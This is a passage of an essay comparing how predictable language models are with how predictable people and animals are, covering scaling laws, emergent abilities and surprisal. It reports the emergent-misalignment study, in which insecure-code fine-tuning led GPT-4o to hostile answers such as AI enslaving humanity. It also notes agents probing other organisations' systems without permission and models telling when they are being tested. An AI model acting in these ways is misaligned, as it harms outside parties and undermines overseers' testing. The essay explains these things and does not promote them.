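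Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong one loses c points. The user gives the first model only arithmetic and gets 100 points. She gives the second model every question, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong, for a total of 200 − 100c points. If c is 0.5, she gets 150 points from the second model, but if c is 3, she loses 100. Vafa and colleagues prove more generally that whenever one model correctly answers every question that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions makes the weaker model more successful in use.

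The study is good evidence that our habits of judging people can mislead us about machines. MIT's news office reported that people were better at making such inferences about another person than about a language model. But the participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model before revising each estimate, and someone who uses the same model every day can learn its quirks. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't tell from the study how large the problem is with newer ones.

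### Where machines are regular

Engineers can predict some things about a language model more precisely than anyone can predict a child's education. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average error in predicting the next word or part of a word, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict every word of human writing. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. With their values, doubling the number of weights cuts the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the text cuts the third by about as much. Epoch AI researchers reanalysed the data in 2024 and revised the constants, but each doubling still removed about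 a fifth of its term.

OpenAI used a similar method before it finished training GPT-4, and reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final error from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. But it failed to predict GPT-4's performance on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise even though it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

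Progress across the whole field has been fairly steady too. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one number, its Capabilities Index. It estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch's page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167.

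But Epoch also found that growth before April 2024 had been only about half as fast. Extending that older trend from GPT-4's score of about 126 in March 2023 would have given a score of only about 153 by September 2026. Such a trend is useful until it changes, and no one could have told from this one when it would change. An overall score also doesn't show which particular things a new model will be able to do.

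### Where they are not

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that a model's average error falls smoothly as it grows, but particular abilities may not improve smoothly. In their example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. They also pointed out that people can put almost any question to a language model, so its makers may not learn of an ability until somebody tries it.

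Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. For example, if a model gets each symbol right with probability p, its chance of getting a whole 20-symbol answer right is roughly p²⁰.

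| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The left column rises gradually, while the right column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for nearly right answers. With more gradual scoring, many of the jumps disappeared.

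Their explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but the jumps still matter when only a fully correct answer is useful. A bank can't use a transfer if one of its 20 digits is wrong. The explanation also may not cover every case. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's training error fell below a certain point, even with gradual scoring. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks and found that the expected smooth trend fitted well only 39 per cent of the time.

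Further training can also have effects that its designers did not intend. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when somebody in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a computer security class.

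Experts surveyed before publication found this result highly unexpected, according to a follow-up study by Edward Turner and colleagues. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI traced much of the effect to a feature inside the model that was also active for morally questionable characters in its training text. They removed most of the effect by training the model on a few hundred good examples. The explanation is familiar from human behaviour, since someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program may well be malicious in other ways. Human culture helped researchers understand the behaviour afterwards, but it hadn't enabled experts to predict it.

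AI systems have also behaved unexpectedly outside deliberate experiments. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had entered or probed other organisations' computer systems without permission.

### Are people and animals more predictable?

People predict one another very well in ordinary situations. Many times a day, drivers trust strangers to stop at red lights, though a mistake could kill them. We do much worse in unfamiliar situations. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram asked psychiatrists how many people would obey an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. The psychiatrists predicted that about one in a thousand would continue to the highest voltage. In the best-known versions of the experiment, more than 60 per cent did.

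We also predict the course of people's lives badly. In a study published in 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams detailed data on more than 4,000 families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Even the best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four pieces of information.

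It is harder to imagine being another animal, but biologists can still learn to predict what animals do. Hoffman (2015), in *Evolving AI*, describes a goose that abandons its eggs to look after a volleyball, and a male beetle that tries to mate with a beer bottle. Nobody would predict either behavior by imagining themselves in the animal's place. But once biologists have learned by experiment that the goose prefers larger eggs, they can predict how it will respond to other large round objects. People who study machines can also use experiments to predict behavior, rather than relying on imagination.

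Hoffman also warned that evolution itself can be unpredictable. In mathematical models of evolution, competition among as few as four strategies can produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different results. He concluded that nobody could say precisely what forms AI would take. But he confidently predicted that its strengths and weaknesses would be the reverse of ours, which has turned out to describe language models well.

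A mind's origin is therefore a poor guide to how predictable it will be. Noema makes the related point that whether a being is natural or engineered no longer tells us how to deal with it. An octopus evolved, but its mind is probably much less like ours than an emulated human brain would be. Predictability depends more on how closely a mind resembles ones we already know and how much we have been able to study it.

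Engineers can run the same model millions of times, so they can estimate an upper limit on how often it misbehaves. If a behaviour never appears in n independent tests, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.03 per cent. But if people use the model 100 million times a day, a rate of 0.03 per cent would mean 30,000 cases a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use, and researchers have found that some models can often tell when they are being tested. A fault in one copy is also likely to be present in every other copy, whereas people mostly don't share each other's odd habits.

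The 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol shows that a machine and a human can surprise each other. In the second game, AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, made a move that it estimated a human player would have only one chance in 10,000 of choosing, a surprisal of about 13 bits. Commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Two games later, Lee played a brilliant move to which AlphaGo had given about the same probability, and he won.

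### Surprise at a mind and surprise at what it does

We can use surprisal to keep the existence of a machine apart from its behaviour. Let A be the arrival of human-level machine intelligence by some date, and B something that it then does. Since P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B|A), their surprisals add:

s(A and B) = s(A) + s(B|A).

If someone gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving, its arrival is 1 bit of surprise. If the machine then does something she had given one chance in 10,000, that adds about 13 bits, but the surprise of the arrival is still only 1 bit. Similarly, parents aren't surprised that their daughter can think, even though they often can't guess what she will think next.

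Horwich's account of surprise leads to the same answer, because it ties surprise to the assumption that an event casts doubt on. Betley and colleagues' result casts doubt on the assumption that training a model to write bad code will affect only its code, but not on physicalism or on the claim that engineers can build intelligence without a theory of it. If anything, the result fits that claim, since engineers without a theory should expect discoveries like this.

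Unpredictability therefore does not count against the claims that human-level machines are possible and feasible. It makes predicting their arrival harder, because a useful ability may appear sooner or later than expected from the general trend. It counts most directly against the claim that we understand them, since people who fully understood a machine could predict what it would do in most situations.

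Nothing models have done so far refutes the claim that intelligent machines should be no more puzzling than people, when that claim is about how minds can exist. But it is false at present about behaviour for many everyday purposes, because we can use what a person has just done to predict her next action better than we can do the same for a model.
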